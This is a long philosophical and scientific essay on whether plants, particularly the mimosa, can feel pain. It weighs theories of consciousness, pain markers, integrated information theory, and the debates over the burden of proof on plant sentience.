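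Anaesthetics can help a plant under stress, because ether acts as a mild stress that prepares the plant for a worse one. This has little to do with relief. According to Pavlovič, ether changes the activity of more than half of the roughly 21,500 genes his group tracked in thale cress. Many of the changes resemble the response to heat, and plants treated with ether then survive heat better. Larger amounts are poisonous, and tomato plants left in ether for 24 hours soon died.

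Researchers could test the self-anaesthesia idea with thale cress mutants that cannot detect ethylene. If ethylene dulls the response to injury, a second wound should produce a stronger electrical signal in the mutants than in normal plants. This result would show that plants turn down their own wound signals, as thale cress roots do after a series of calcium pulses. Calling this pain relief would also require a reason to think that the plants felt pain.

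## Could an organism without neurons have experience?

A plant's ethylene could relieve its pain only if plants can feel pain, and many sceptics think that nothing without a nervous system can. The meaning of the word "experience" does not settle this, because a nervous system like ours is not conceptually necessary for consciousness. The 2023 paper *Anesthesia for non-traditional consciousness* makes this point, with plants as its example of a debated case. The disagreement is about what produces experience in the actual world, and whether anything in a mimosa does the same.

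### A brain above a threshold

The neuroscientist Todd Feinberg and the evolutionary biologist Jon Mallatt surveyed the anatomy, physiology and behaviour of many animal groups to work out when consciousness evolved. *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (Taiz, Alkon and colleagues, 2019) uses their survey to argue against plant experience. It describes a "threshold brain" with three abilities. This brain maps what the senses detect, so that signals from neighbouring points on the skin stay next to each other at each stage on the way to the brain. It has built-in emotional reactions, such as fear and appetite. It also links what it senses to those emotions and remembers the link. On this hypothesis, experience emerges when millions of neurons combine all of this from moment to moment. Only vertebrates, arthropods (such as insects and crabs) and cephalopods (such as octopuses)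 met the criteria. Taiz and colleagues put the likelihood that plants are conscious at "effectively nil".

A year later, Mallatt and colleagues set out two tests based on the same work. Their test for emotional experience is high-capacity operant learning, which means learning an entirely new behaviour that uses the whole body. A rat that learns to walk to a lever and press it for food passes, but a severed spinal cord that learns to hold up a leg fails because it can learn only that one movement. Their test for experience of the surroundings is whether the organism builds detailed maps of the world and its own body from several senses. They assume that an organism would not use energy to build such maps unless it found its way by them, and they also assume that it experiences the maps.

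A mimosa fails both tests, because its leaves have a small, fixed set of movements and nobody has shown that any plant holds a map of its surroundings. Taiz and colleagues discuss the leaf-closing when they question the habituation experiments and the argument from anaesthetics, and when they contrast movement by turgor with movement by muscles and nerves. But the leaf-closing does not affect their verdict, which rests on plants having no brain and so applies equally to an oak.

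Monica Gagliano, who led the experiments with falling mimosas and peas in a maze, objected in Mongabay's *Are plants conscious?* (2019) that researchers cannot uncritically apply criteria for animal consciousness to plants. Passing a test can be good evidence of experience even if failing it is poor evidence against it. For example, a newborn baby cannot walk to a lever, but few people conclude that it feels nothing. Taiz and colleagues report Feinberg and Mallatt's principle that only animals with a nervous system and a basic core brain show consciousness "with any certainty". This principle concerns where we can be sure of finding experience, and it does not rule out experience elsewhere.

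Robinson and colleagues reply that any inquiry has to start from humans, because they are the only organisms whose consciousness is beyond doubt. They accept that most theories rely heavily on the human case, and suggest looking in other organisms for markers of the simplest kind of human experience. Such work has already produced credible evidence of consciousness in monkeys, dolphins and crows.

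Mallatt and colleagues add that their two tests, which rest on separate lines of reasoning, pick out the same three groups of animals. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both abilities take a great many neurons and are most useful to an animal that moves around. They would tend to occur together even if neither had anything to do with experience. The threshold view is a good reason not to attribute experience to a mimosa, but a weaker reason to deny that it has any.

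### Would a plant have any use for it?

Taiz and colleagues also argue from evolution. They date neurons to about 500 million years ago, when animals began to hunt one another, and think that brains evolved because they helped animals find food, escape and mate. Plants make their food from light and stay where they are, so natural selection favoured saving energy. In a news release from his university, UC Santa Cruz, Taiz calls the brain "a very expensive organ" that would bring a plant no advantage. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest.

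The energy a brain uses is a good explanation of why plants have no brains, but nobody claims that they have brains like ours. *Plants are alive* (Baluška and Mancuso, 2020) even calls the idea that plants have actual neurons "clearly insane". If a plant had experience, something other than a brain would have to produce it, and nobody knows how much energy that would take. Plants can also give up energy when the benefit is large enough, as a mimosa does whenever it loses light by closing its leaves.

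The argument that plants have no need of experience is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that experience does something useful. T. H. Huxley denied this, comparing consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no effect on the engine. If he was right, natural selection could neither favour experience nor eliminate it, and we could not infer which organisms have it from whether it would be useful to them. Most people who write about plants, however, reject Huxley's view. Trewavas (2021), in *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems*, holds that consciousness matters biologically because it influences behaviour.

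The remaining question is whether a rooted organism faces problems that experience would help to solve. The philosopher Patricia Churchland wrote in 1986, "If you root yourself in the ground, you can afford to be stupid." Calvo (2017), in *What Is It Like to Be a Plant?*, quotes this and disagrees. He points out that soil is patchy and keeps changing, and that roots have to find water and minerals in it while competing with other roots. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo add that the ability to move from place to place is a poor guide to which organisms have minds.

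The mimosa's leaf-closing is relevant to the argument from need but does not settle it. Like a grazed animal, a grazed mimosa can defend itself within seconds, so if any plant had a use for pain, the mimosa would be a reasonable candidate. But the folding drives grasshoppers away whether or not the plant feels the bite. In animals, pain seems to be useful mainly afterwards, because it makes them protect the injury and avoid whatever caused it. A mimosa cannot keep weight off a wound or stay away from the place where it was hurt, so the argument from need makes plant experience less likely. How much less depends on what experience is for, which nobody has established.

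### Open-ended learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have proposed a different sign of consciousness, which they call unlimited associative learning. An organism has this ability if it can learn about new combinations of stimuli and actions, attach a good or bad value to them, and build on what it has already learned. Such an organism could learn a practically endless number of things.

A mimosa might, for example, learn that blue light together with a certain vibration, but neither alone, comes shortly before a cut, and fold in advance. It might then learn that a puff of warm air comes before the light and vibration, and fold at the warm air. If the cuts stopped, it would stop folding at these signals. Nobody has reported anything like this in a plant. Even if the pea experiment had held up, it would have shown only a single link between a breeze and a light.

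Ginsburg and Jablonka, in *Sentience in plants*, apply this standard and find flaws in three arguments for plant consciousness: that all living things are sentient, that the phloem closely resembles a nervous system, and that plants are the cognitive equals of sentient animals. Leaf-closing would matter to them only as a convenient response to train, since it is quick and easy to see. The same learning shown through a bending stem would be equally good evidence of sentience.

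The idea behind the marker comes partly from genetics. DNA can carry a practically endless variety of messages, and Ginsburg and Jablonka treat open-ended learning as a similar landmark in the evolution of consciousness. In *On plants and principles*, their commentary on the framework, Linson, Ponkshe and Calvo see a critical oversight in this argument from unlimited heredity. If they are right, the marker loses some of its theoretical support, but it is still supported by evidence that people seem to need awareness for some of the learning it involves.

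A more serious worry is that experience could be older and simpler than this kind of learning. A creature might feel pain without being able to learn much from it. Ginsburg and Jablonka can accept this, because they treat such learning as a sign that consciousness has evolved, and the absence of a sign proves little by itself. Their case against plant consciousness therefore depends less on the mimosa's failure to learn in this way than on whether they are right about the three arguments for plant consciousness.

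### Feedback between neurons

Most theories of consciousness come from research on people and try to explain why we notice only some of what reaches our senses. Robinson and colleagues summarise the main ones. The table compares four of them with the closest known equivalent in a mimosa.

| Theory | What makes a perception conscious | Nearest thing in a mimosa |
|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | It is strong enough to enter a network that spreads it across the brain | The signal from a cut, which spreads beyond the damaged part of the leaf |
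| Recurrent processing | Later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones | Chemical feedback within cells |
| Higher-order theories | The brain represents its own perceptions | Nothing known |
| Predictive coding | The brain predicts its input and corrects its errors | Moving more before the lights are due |

The comparisons in the right-hand column are generous. A workspace selects one item from many and makes it available for memory, speech and planning, whereas a wound signal makes leaves fold and switches on defences. The mimosas that moved before the lights came on may have relied on an internal clock or stored starch. Calvo himself leaves prediction out of his argument because it can happen unconsciously.

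Critics' strongest argument against experience in plants is the lack of evidence for recurrent processing. Nobody has recorded electrical feedback between distant tissues in a plant, and according to Mallatt and colleagues, most people who study consciousness in animals agree that consciousness depends on such feedback.

Defenders of plant experience can object that these theories explain how conscious and unconscious processing differ in a brain capable of both, but were not designed to identify which things can be conscious at all. A theory that requires neurons excludes plants by definition, but if only the pattern of signalling matters, another material might carry the same pattern. Trewavas takes the second view, comparing oscillations of calcium in a plant's growing tips with the signals that pass back and forth between the thalamus and the cortex of the human brain.

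Feedback is very common. A thermostat has it, and so does almost every chemical pathway in a cell, including those in the liver. Anyone who treats feedback alone as evidence of experience has to say how much is enough, and of what kind. Trewavas's comparison shows that plants have feedback loops but doesn't specify the amount or kind that experience requires, so it doesn't show that plants meet the requirement.

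### Strings and flutes

In *Nanna*, his 1848 book on the mental life of plants, Gustav Fechner argued that feeling should not depend on what an organism is made of. Fechner, who later founded the experimental study of sensation, rejected the assumption that feeling needs nerves. As Parovel recounts, he pointed out that a violin needs strings to make music but a flute does not, so nerves might be just one means of producing sensation. He added that plants feed and breathe without a brain, and he questioned why feeling should be the one function that requires one.

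Fechner imagined that plant experience was unlike ours. A plant stands in earth, air and light all its life and has no separate sense organs, so he thought the whole plant might sense the wind much as an eardrum does. He denied that plants remember or look ahead, but thought their sensations might be more intense than ours for that reason. Psychologists dismissed his book as too spiritual, and botanists dismissed it as unscientific.

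We know flutes make music because we can hear them, but nobody has an independent way of detecting sensation in a plant. The flute comparison therefore shows only that feeling might have several sources. Feeling might equally be like the sound of a violin, which no flute can make. Fechner could accept this. According to Parovel, he was trying to show that plant experience was plausible and to clear away prejudice against it, and didn't claim to have proved anything. The argument works for that limited purpose, since nobody has explained why nerves in particular should give rise to feeling.

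In her 2026 paper, Parovel writes that modern research supports Fechner's intuition, citing the transmitters and electrical signals that plants use. These findings show that plants send signals without nerves, but not that the signals do what nerves do for experience. She also correctly says that habituation in the mimosa confirms one of his observations. But a plant that remembers being dropped fits poorly with Fechner's larger view that plants live entirely in the present.

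Fechner discussed leaf-closing, along with the stamens of the barberry flower, which spring inwards when touched, but leaf-closing was not central to his case. He wondered just as readily whether a water lily enjoys opening in sunlight.

Reasoning by analogy has misled botanists before. Taiz and colleagues recount that, after the discovery that plants reproduce sexually, Sébastien Vaillant described stamens as driven by violent desires in a 1717 lecture, and Erasmus Darwin, Charles's grandfather, believed that the parts of a flower had feelings. Taiz and colleagues regard today's claims about plant consciousness as a new wave of the same Romantic biology, prompted by concern for the environment. That may explain why the idea is popular, but people's motives for believing it have no bearing on whether it is true.

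### Plants and insects

Calvo's argument is more detailed than Fechner's and starts from a 2016 claim by the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein that insects have experience. They argued that basic awareness in mammals depends on the midbrain, which combines information from the senses and the body into a single model of the animal's position in its surroundings, and that part of the insect brain does the same job. They denied experience to box jellyfish, which have no central control, and to the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has a central nervous system but responds only to its immediate surroundings. They also ruled out plants, without discussion.

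Calvo accepts their standard for the sake of argument and tries to show that plants meet it. Plants have no central nervous system, but they combine signals about light, gravity, water and other conditions across the whole body. They also respond to more than current conditions. In a 2010 experiment, pea roots grew more in soil where the nutrient level was rising than in soil where it was higher but steady, as if anticipating future levels. Calvo concludes that some plants may have experience if insects do.

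He leaves the mimosa out of this argument, so the best-known philosophical defence of plant experience gives no weight to leaf-closing. The mimosa and the Venus flytrap are the first plants that come to mind, he writes, but they "won't serve our purpose". This is because a case for plants in general cannot depend on a couple of showy species, and because *C. elegans* can also habituate and learn but still fails Barron and Klein's test. His preferred example is dodder, a parasitic vine that finds its hosts by smell and grows towards tomato plants rather than wheat.

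Mallatt and colleagues object that all of Calvo's examples involve following a trail. A root that follows a chemical gradient is reacting to what reaches it now. As an example of real planning, they cite experiments in which a jumping spider saw prey on one of two perches from the top of a cylinder. To reach it, the spider had to climb down to the ground, where it could no longer see the prey, and choose between two winding routes. Clear plastic enclosed the prey, so there was no smell to follow. The spiders usually chose the correct route two to four times as often as the wrong one.

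The pea roots don't fit this objection perfectly, because they preferred a rising nutrient level to a higher one. But detecting a trend is easy. Suppose one patch of soil stays at 10 units of nutrient while another rises from 2 to 4 to 6. A cell that compares each reading with a stored trace of the last will register no change in the first patch and a rise of 2 in the second, without any model of the future. Robinson and colleagues describe bacteria that steer by this kind of comparison, using only a few chemical reactions.

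Calvo replies to critics that we may be misjudging plants as we might misjudge patients with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but almost completely paralysed. Without a way to communicate, these patients could seem to have no mental life. The comparison is a fair warning against trusting appearances, but doctors have other reasons to think a locked-in patient is conscious, since the patient has a working human brain and was conscious before the illness. The question is whether there are any such reasons to think that dodder or a mimosa is conscious.

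### A measure for any physical system

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed, equates consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi). *Towards a comparative science of emotion* explains that Φ measures the information a whole system carries that is lost when the system is divided into parts. The theory applies to any physical system, with or without neurons, and allows degrees of consciousness.

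A toy example shows the idea, using a simplified early form of the measure. Take two units, each either on or off. In system A, each unit repeats its own last state. In system B, each unit copies the *other* unit's last state. In both systems, anyone who knows the present state of both units can work out the previous state exactly, which is 2 bits of information. Looked at separately, each unit in A still reveals its own past (1 bit each), but a unit in B reveals nothing about its own past, because its state came from its partner. So

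Φ = information in the whole − information in the separate parts

- system A: 2 − (1 + 1) = 0
- system B: 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits

System A is two separate things, while system B holds information only as a pair. Advocates use this contrast to explain why the cerebellum contributes little to consciousness even though it contains most of the brain's neurons. Its many modules are independent, like the two parts of system A. The cortex and thalamus interact extensively and should have a high Φ.

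In later versions of integrated information theory, a chain of parts that pass a signal only one way has a Φ of zero. The Φ of the mimosa's folding signal need not be zero, because neighbouring cells in a leaf can probably excite each other in either direction, but no one appears to have calculated it. Where systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious under the theory, so a mimosa might be one faint subject or a separate subject in every cell.

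Trewavas thinks that plant consciousness is in the meristems, the growing regions at the tips of shoots and roots. If a tip is sliced lengthwise, neither half works until it has regenerated, which he says is what one would expect of a region that integrates information. If he is right, a mature plant contains many joined but distinct centres of awareness. The evidence is weak, because loss of function shows that the parts depend on one another, as the parts of a bicycle do, but not how much information they integrate.

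When a mimosa is touched gently, the electrical signal stops at the base of the finger, so it would never reach a growing tip. On Trewavas's account, the plant might register a cut, whose signals travel further, but feel nothing from a gentle touch, even though that is the touch people say makes it flinch.

Calvo, Baluška and Trewavas also cited the theory in a paper defending plant consciousness. Mallatt, Taiz and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Integrated information theory does not make plant consciousness more convincing* (2021). They pointed out that the theory attributes consciousness to various non-living systems, whereas Calvo and his co-authors confined consciousness to living things, and concluded that the theory therefore does not support plant consciousness as claimed.

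This shows that Calvo and his co-authors cannot hold both views, but they could give up the restriction to living things. The theory would then allow experience in a mimosa, but also in some simple circuits, which many critics see as the real problem. *The Problem with Phi*, a 2015 critique, reports another surprising implication. Tononi and his collaborator Christof Koch hold that an electronic device wired like a brain would be conscious, but that an ordinary computer simulating the same brain would not be, however similarly the two behaved. On this theory, consciousness does not depend on behavior, so the folding of a leaf is no evidence either way.

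Ruan and Li (2024), in *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*, defend the theory against the charge of pseudoscience but think it combines two claims, one about systems autonomous or complex enough to hold together as a unit and the other about consciousness. They attribute much of the criticism to the gap between the two. If they are right, a plant could be such a system and still feel nothing, and a high Φ in a meristem would show only that the meristem works as a unit.

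### Every cell, or everything

The psychologist Arthur Reber proposed in 2016 that consciousness began with the first cells, about 3.8 billion years ago, and that every living cell still has it. Baluška has since developed the idea with him. If they are right, every living cell in a mimosa has experience, and the leaf-closing is irrelevant to whether it does. The motor cells that close the leaves would be no more conscious than cells in a maize root or a human toenail bed.

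Robinson and colleagues point out that the theory first attributed only the most basic form of consciousness to cells, while recent versions include self-awareness. Reber and his co-authors now treat "sentience", "consciousness", "cognition" and "intelligence" as near-synonyms, which makes it easy to slide from saying that a cell processes information to saying that it feels.

Robinson and colleagues object to the theory because, they argue, a bacterium's choice of direction comes down to a few reactions that simple equations describe, "leaving no place for consciousness". That goes too far, because a complete physical explanation of a response does not rule out feeling. A better objection is that the equations explain the bacterium's behaviour without consciousness, so the behaviour is not evidence of it.

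The human body is harder to reconcile with the idea that every cell is conscious. Mallatt and colleagues point out that brain injuries diminish a person's consciousness, but losing other cells does not. The nervous system also does much that the person never notices, which is hard to explain if every nerve cell is conscious. Reber answers the first point by proposing that when nervous systems evolved, the body's other cells transferred some of their consciousness to them but remained conscious themselves. Mallatt and colleagues call this probably untestable, and Reber himself called it a speculative framework.

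He could answer the second point similarly, by saying that each nerve cell has its own experience, which the person does not share. But if billions of conscious cells in a person's body can contribute nothing to what the person feels, a mimosa made of conscious cells need not feel a touch. Baluška and his colleagues think that small consciousnesses can merge, and suggest that a plant cell descends from four simpler cells whose separate consciousnesses became one. Mallatt and colleagues found that Baluška's group offered no evidence for this. Without a rule for when such merging happens, the theory implies that the cells of a leaf are conscious but leaves open whether the mimosa is.

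Some authors reject the idea that every cell is conscious but keep part of it. *A litmus test for plant consciousness*, a 2025 proposal, requires processes across a tissue to be closely coordinated in time, a condition that single cells would rarely meet.

Panpsychism, the view that some form of experience is present throughout nature, extends the same reasoning beyond living things. Fechner held a version of it. Trewavas quotes the biologist Conrad Waddington, who credited a related argument to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. The argument is that we know consciousness exists in ourselves, so something akin to it must exist in everything. Waddington found this very hard to refute. Panpsychism avoids having to explain how experience could arise from matter that had none.

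Panpsychism does little to settle whether a mimosa has experience. If the plant's particles have some trace of experience, so do the particles of its pot, and few panpsychists think the pot as a whole feels anything. They must also explain which arrangements of matter form a single subject, and that brings back the dispute about brains, feedback and integration. Calvo says his own argument doesn't depend on panpsychism, which is wise, because people who wonder whether a mimosa feels touch usually mean more than the kind of experience that everything would have.

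### Emotion without feeling, and questions without answers

Parovel uses Fechner to suggest that plants might feel without thinking. *Plant emotion revisited*, also published in February 2026, argues instead that plants cannot feel, because they have no brain, but that they have a signalling system that does what emotions do in animals. The paper calls this *emotus plantarum*. In people, some emotional processes happen without awareness, and the paper suggests that in plants they all might.

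One way to distinguish reflexes from emotions is that a reflex ties one stimulus rigidly to one response, while an emotion creates a delay in which the organism can prepare several possible actions and take in more of the situation. By that standard, the mimosa's folding is a reflex, since the leaf closes as soon as the signal arrives. How long the leaf stays shut is a little more like an emotion, because it varies with the plant's supply of light.

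The new term, *emotus plantarum*, does not seem to add anything. The paper proposes to detect it by measuring electrical signals and other physiological processes, but biologists already measure these and explain them without emotion. To be useful, the term would need to predict something that ordinary plant physiology does not. The paper defends it as a third option between a mechanical plant and a conscious one. There is room for such an option, but explanations based on hormones, calcium and electrical signals already provide it. The paper denies that plants feel, but less firmly than it first appears, because it leaves open the possibility that they have some kind of "awareness" without a brain.

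Chauncey Maher argues in *The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness* that "is conscious" may be neither true nor false of plants. When we rightly call a creature conscious, he says, we rely without noticing on many traits that usually go together. A dog, for instance, flinches, yelps, learns, guards a wound and has a brain. In a mimosa these traits do not all occur together, because the leaf draws back from a touch but the plant has no brain and cannot yelp.

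The obvious objection to Maher is that there seems to be a fact about whether being touched feels like something to the mimosa, however we use the word "conscious" and even if nobody can ever find out. Maher's position is strongest as a claim about our concept of consciousness. We learned to apply "conscious" to people and animals, and that may not settle how to apply it to a plant. There could still be a fact that the concept fails to capture. Leaf-closing matters more to Maher's view than to any of the others, because it is one of the few traits that make people hesitate over whether a mimosa is conscious when they would not hesitate over a cabbage.

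## What evidence would show that a plant feels, and who has to supply it?

A dog that has cut its paw yelps, licks the wound and may avoid the place where it was hurt. Nobody can observe the dog's pain directly, so researchers look for markers, observable traits that they take as evidence of experience. They have used markers to argue that fish, crabs and bees feel pain. Defenders of plant experience ask why researchers should look for markers only in animals.

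Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023) take up this question in *Plant sentience?*, which the journal *Animal Sentience* published with thirty commentaries and a reply. They argue that people leave plants out of discussions of sentience because they wrongly think plant behaviour is inflexible and underestimate what plants' electrical signals do. According to a commentary by the biologist Carel ten Cate (2023), *Plant sentience*, their case rests on claims that plants communicate, distinguish relatives from strangers, balance competing needs and learn from experience. They do not claim to have shown that plants feel, but they ask researchers to investigate the possibility as rigorously as they would in an animal.

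### The charge of a double standard

Nicolas Rouleau and Michael Levin, two commentators quoted in Terrill and Veit's *Better to be a Pig Dissatisfied than a Plant Satisfied* (2024), state the complaint most directly: researchers infer feeling in other animals from behaviour that goes with feeling in humans, but refuse to do the same for plants. In their reply, Calvo and Segundo-Ortin discuss double standards and the opposite risk of describing plants as if they were people or animals.

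Experiments on hermit crabs illustrate the kind of evidence at issue. These crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one unless they have another to move into. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers shocked crabs inside their shells, raising the voltage until they came out. Crabs in a preferred type of shell left at 17.7 volts on average, and those in a less preferred type at 15.0. In another experiment, 95% of the crabs left their shells in plain water, 80% in water with a harmless smell, and 41% in water that smelled of a predator. A simple reflex would not depend on the shell or the smell, so Elwood concludes that the crabs were making decisions. He calls the results consistent with pain but not proof of it.

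A mimosa also adjusts its response to circumstances, reopening its leaves sooner when shaded. A defender of plant experience can reasonably ask why this adjustment counts as evidence of feeling in the crab but not in the plant.

Critics of plant feeling have not always been even-handed. Draguhn and colleagues list four behaviours that indicate pain: learning new ways to avoid harm, avoiding a place where harm occurred, rubbing or guarding a wound, and taking painkillers. In 2020 they wrote that cephalopods and many arthropods meet these criteria and that plants seem not to. But *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, a 2023 review, found no evidence that any arthropod prefers painkillers. At least for crabs and their relatives, this was because nobody had looked. According to *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research*, a 2021 review, researchers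 had tested these animals on 14 of 17 pain criteria, and the animals met all 14. The other three concerned relief from pain, such as giving something up to get a painkiller.

Draguhn and colleagues were therefore too generous to arthropods on one criterion. Correcting the mistake does little to strengthen the case for plants, because the crabs still have 14 results in their favour.

### Equal evidence, unequal starting points

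Someone can apply the same standard to a crab and a mimosa and still reach different verdicts. By Bayes' rule, a marker that is three times as likely in organisms that feel triples the odds of feeling, whatever the organism. Someone who starts with even odds for the crab and odds of 1 to 99 for the mimosa then gets

- crab: 1 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, a probability of 75%
- mimosa: 1 to 99 becomes 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%

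The marker is equally strong evidence for both. Four independent markers of this strength would multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The crab would reach about 99%, and the mimosa would reach odds of 81 to 99, or a probability of 45%. So someone can start with a low estimate and still be open to evidence, since a handful of good markers would make the mimosa a serious candidate. But the markers have to be independent, because four behaviours that all follow from one simple mechanism are little more evidence than one.

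The charge of a double standard is then about the starting estimates. Birch contrasts plants with octopuses, in which researchers have clearly demonstrated pain markers first developed for mammals and identified plausible neural substrates for sentience. Plants have neither kind of support, although defenders of plant sentience object to counting the second because it gives an organism credit for having a nervous system.

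Browning and Birch discuss *Paramecium*, a single cell that backs away from strong salt solution or acid and may fire off small defensive threads. Most people would not say that it is in pain, and the obvious reason is that it has no nervous system. But fish lack the layered neocortex of mammals, and many researchers still think that fish feel pain. We need a reason why one absence should block the inference and the other should not. Browning and Birch say that anyone who infers pain from behaviour alone needs a "theory of defeaters", an account of which facts about an organism cancel the inference.

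Without an agreed theory of consciousness, no one can give a complete account of this kind, but a partial one is possible. Fish have the deeper brain structures that process signals of damage in mammals, and Draguhn and colleagues note that some researchers locate raw pain there. A fish may therefore have something that serves the same function as the neocortex, but nobody has found a candidate in a mimosa. Terrill and Veit report that several commentators, including the neuroscientists Antonio and Hanna Damasio, rejected the article's comparison between a plant's veins and an animal's nerves for much the same reason. The Damasios also doubt that responding to stimuli, or losing the response under an anaesthetic, is strong evidence of sentience.

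### Who owes the proof?

Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Plant sentience*, credit Segundo-Ortin and Calvo with relying more on evidence and less on speculation than earlier defenders of plant sentience. They mainly object that the two make an extraordinary claim without accepting the full burden of proving it. They also say that the two offer a false choice between hardwired plants and sentient ones, play down contrary evidence and pass over simpler explanations.

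Terrill and Veit point out that sceptics about animal feeling have long made the same appeal to simplicity. The cases differ because a dog's nervous system works much as ours does, while a mimosa has no nervous system. The simplest view is that similar nervous systems produce similar pain, so anyone who says a dog feels nothing has to explain the difference. The mimosa's folding already has a fairly good explanation in terms of calcium, ions and water.

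In a 2020 survey that Terrill and Veit cite, only about 7% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that some plants are conscious. But how much evidence people must supply depends on what they claim. They need strong evidence to say that plants feel, or to flatly deny it. They need much less to say that the question deserves an experiment, provided that someone can describe an experiment whose result would matter. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo mostly make this last claim, but their critics sometimes respond as if they had made the first.

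They occasionally go further than the modest claim. Bennett (2023), in *Cognition is not evidence of sentience*, quotes them as saying that plants have many abilities once thought exclusive to animals, so there is no reason to assume that plants cannot be sentient. Bennett, who studies plant signalling and is undecided about plant cognition, replies that the existence of one thing is not evidence for another just because nobody can rule the other out. He is right about that inference, because removing a reason to deny that plants are sentient leaves the question open.

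He also says that no evidence of cognition in plants could ever be evidence of sentience, which is too strong. If feeling organisms are more likely than unfeeling ones to have some ability, then finding that ability in an organism raises the odds that it feels at least a little, as in the calculation above. And if his rule held for animals too, we would lose much of the case for feeling in crabs and bees. Gutfreund accepts something close to this, arguing that the scientific method cannot settle which organisms are sentient and that the article on plants exposes a weakness in the whole science of animal consciousness.

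Some defenders of plant sentience want to reverse the burden of proof. According to Terrill and Veit, Tilo Henning and Moritz Mittelbach propose plant sentience as the null hypothesis, the assumption that researchers keep until the data reject it. Nobody knows which data would reject it, so the assumption would stand indefinitely, and the same is true of the opposite assumption. Terrill and Veit say that complex behaviour does not prove sentience but shifts the burden towards those who deny it. How far it shifts depends on how often complex behaviour occurs without feeling, so the cells that solve mazes and the severed spinal cords that learn are relevant here too.

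More recent work has not much changed who bears the burden of proof. In *Do Plants Have Cognition?*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Florka (2025) concludes that the science of consciousness is too young to rule out sentience in plants, but that neither the evidence nor current theory gives a reason to attribute it to them.

### Experiments before definitions

Taiz and colleagues claimed that plants are not conscious because they lack the necessary brain. In *Experiment Rather Than Define* (2020), Maher objected that the survey behind this claim covered only animals, and so assumed from the start that nothing else was conscious. He did not think a definition could help, because even if we understand what it is for a person to have an experience, we still do not know what would count as the same sort of thing in a plant. He proposed trying out the concept on plants in a long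 series of learning experiments and keeping it, perhaps in an altered form, if it proved useful.

In a letter printed next to Maher's, Calvo and Trewavas add that biologists study life without an agreed definition of it. But biologists who disagree about whether a virus is alive can still agree on whether it is copying itself, while people who disagree about whether a mimosa feels have no comparable observation to agree on. Maher's plan would show which kinds of learning plants are capable of, but we would still need a reason to connect any of them with feeling.

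Segundo-Ortin and Calvo propose learning as a marker of sentience, so Baciadonna, Macri and Giurfa reviewed the reports of associative learning in plants. They found that the studies either lacked essential controls or produced results that others could not replicate. They conclude that learning cannot yet support the case for plant sentience, but they want the research to continue.

Two other proposals try to connect behaviour with experience more closely. Ivanchei and colleagues say that anyone trying to demonstrate plant sentience should first find a way to separate conscious from unconscious processing in a plant, as psychologists do in people. Leonard Dung, another commentator, had already listed this kind of separation as a strong criterion for animals. *A critical review of plant sentience* (2024) recommends looking for clusters of abilities that consciousness seems to make possible,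 an approach Birch developed for animals. It finds that nobody has tested plants this way, and that the similarities between plants and animals cited so far do not indicate consciousness.

One of these abilities might be keeping hold of information after an object is gone, which conscious sight seems to help people do. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say that they cannot see an object in front of them, but they can often reach for it with their fingers correctly spaced. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, report that they can no longer do this if they have to wait two seconds before reaching.

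A comparable test on a mimosa might use a flash of blue light that always comes before a cut. If the plant learned to fold at the flash, researchers could then dim the flash and see how the plant's responses changed. With a bright flash, the plant might link it to a cut a minute later and unlearn the link quickly when the cuts stopped. With a dim flash, it might still respond but lose both abilities together. This pattern would resemble the difference between seeing and not seeing in people, and it would be far better evidence of experience than any result so far. It would not be conclusive, since an ordinary threshold in the signalling between cells might produce the same pattern.

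A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one. The test relies on a contrast between felt and unfelt processing, and a very simple creature might feel everything it responds to and so show no contrast. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Pecere quotes, similarly warns that experiments on unconscious processing use conscious people. They show how much a conscious mind can do unconsciously, but not that a creature with only those abilities has no experience.

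### Scoring the mimosa

Researchers can assess the mimosa against five markers they already use, without waiting for the ideal experiment. Four are on the list by Draguhn and colleagues. Elwood emphasises the fifth, trading one need against another.

**Learning to avoid harm.** Researchers gave shore crabs a choice of two dark shelters, the kind of place where they hide, and delivered shocks in one. The crabs first went back to that shelter, but by the third trial the shocked crabs were more likely to switch. Nobody has shown anything like this in a mimosa. Mason and Lavery write that plants do not learn from the consequences of their actions, but they cite the same paper for this as for the failed pea replication, which tested a different kind of learning. They also say that the more demanding form, operant learning, seems uninvestigated in plants.

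An experimenter could adapt the master and yoked pairs that Grau and colleagues used with rats, replacing the shocks with weak pulses of heat and the raised leg with a folded leaf. If the master plant came to keep its leaf shut for longer than its yoked partner, it would have learned from the consequences of folding. But rats with severed spinal cords pass this test, so the result would count as evidence of feeling only if the plant could also learn quite different responses.

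**Avoiding a place linked with harm.** Marbled crayfish prefer blue light to white, but after researchers shocked them in the blue arm of a maze, most chose the white arm, even a day later without further shocks. A mimosa cannot move away from a place, so failing this test would not be evidence that it lacks feeling. Baluška has suggested that roots show something like negative feelings when they grow away from danger. Draguhn and colleagues answer that even bacteria avoid harmful conditions. This marker also requires avoidance to continue after the harm has gone. The nearest equivalent in a mimosa would be a shoot that kept growing away from a coloured light that had once accompanied wounds.

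Guarding a wound is a possible sign of feeling, and some injured crustaceans rub the damaged spot or limp. A cut mimosa folds leaflets around the wound and often well beyond it, which can look like protection, but leaflets fold the same way after a harmless touch, and the plant does nothing in particular to the wound. Even directed care is an uncertain sign of feeling. Mason and Lavery describe rats without the upper parts of their brains that turn towards an injury and lick or bite it, then go back to grooming as soon as the painful stimulus stops.

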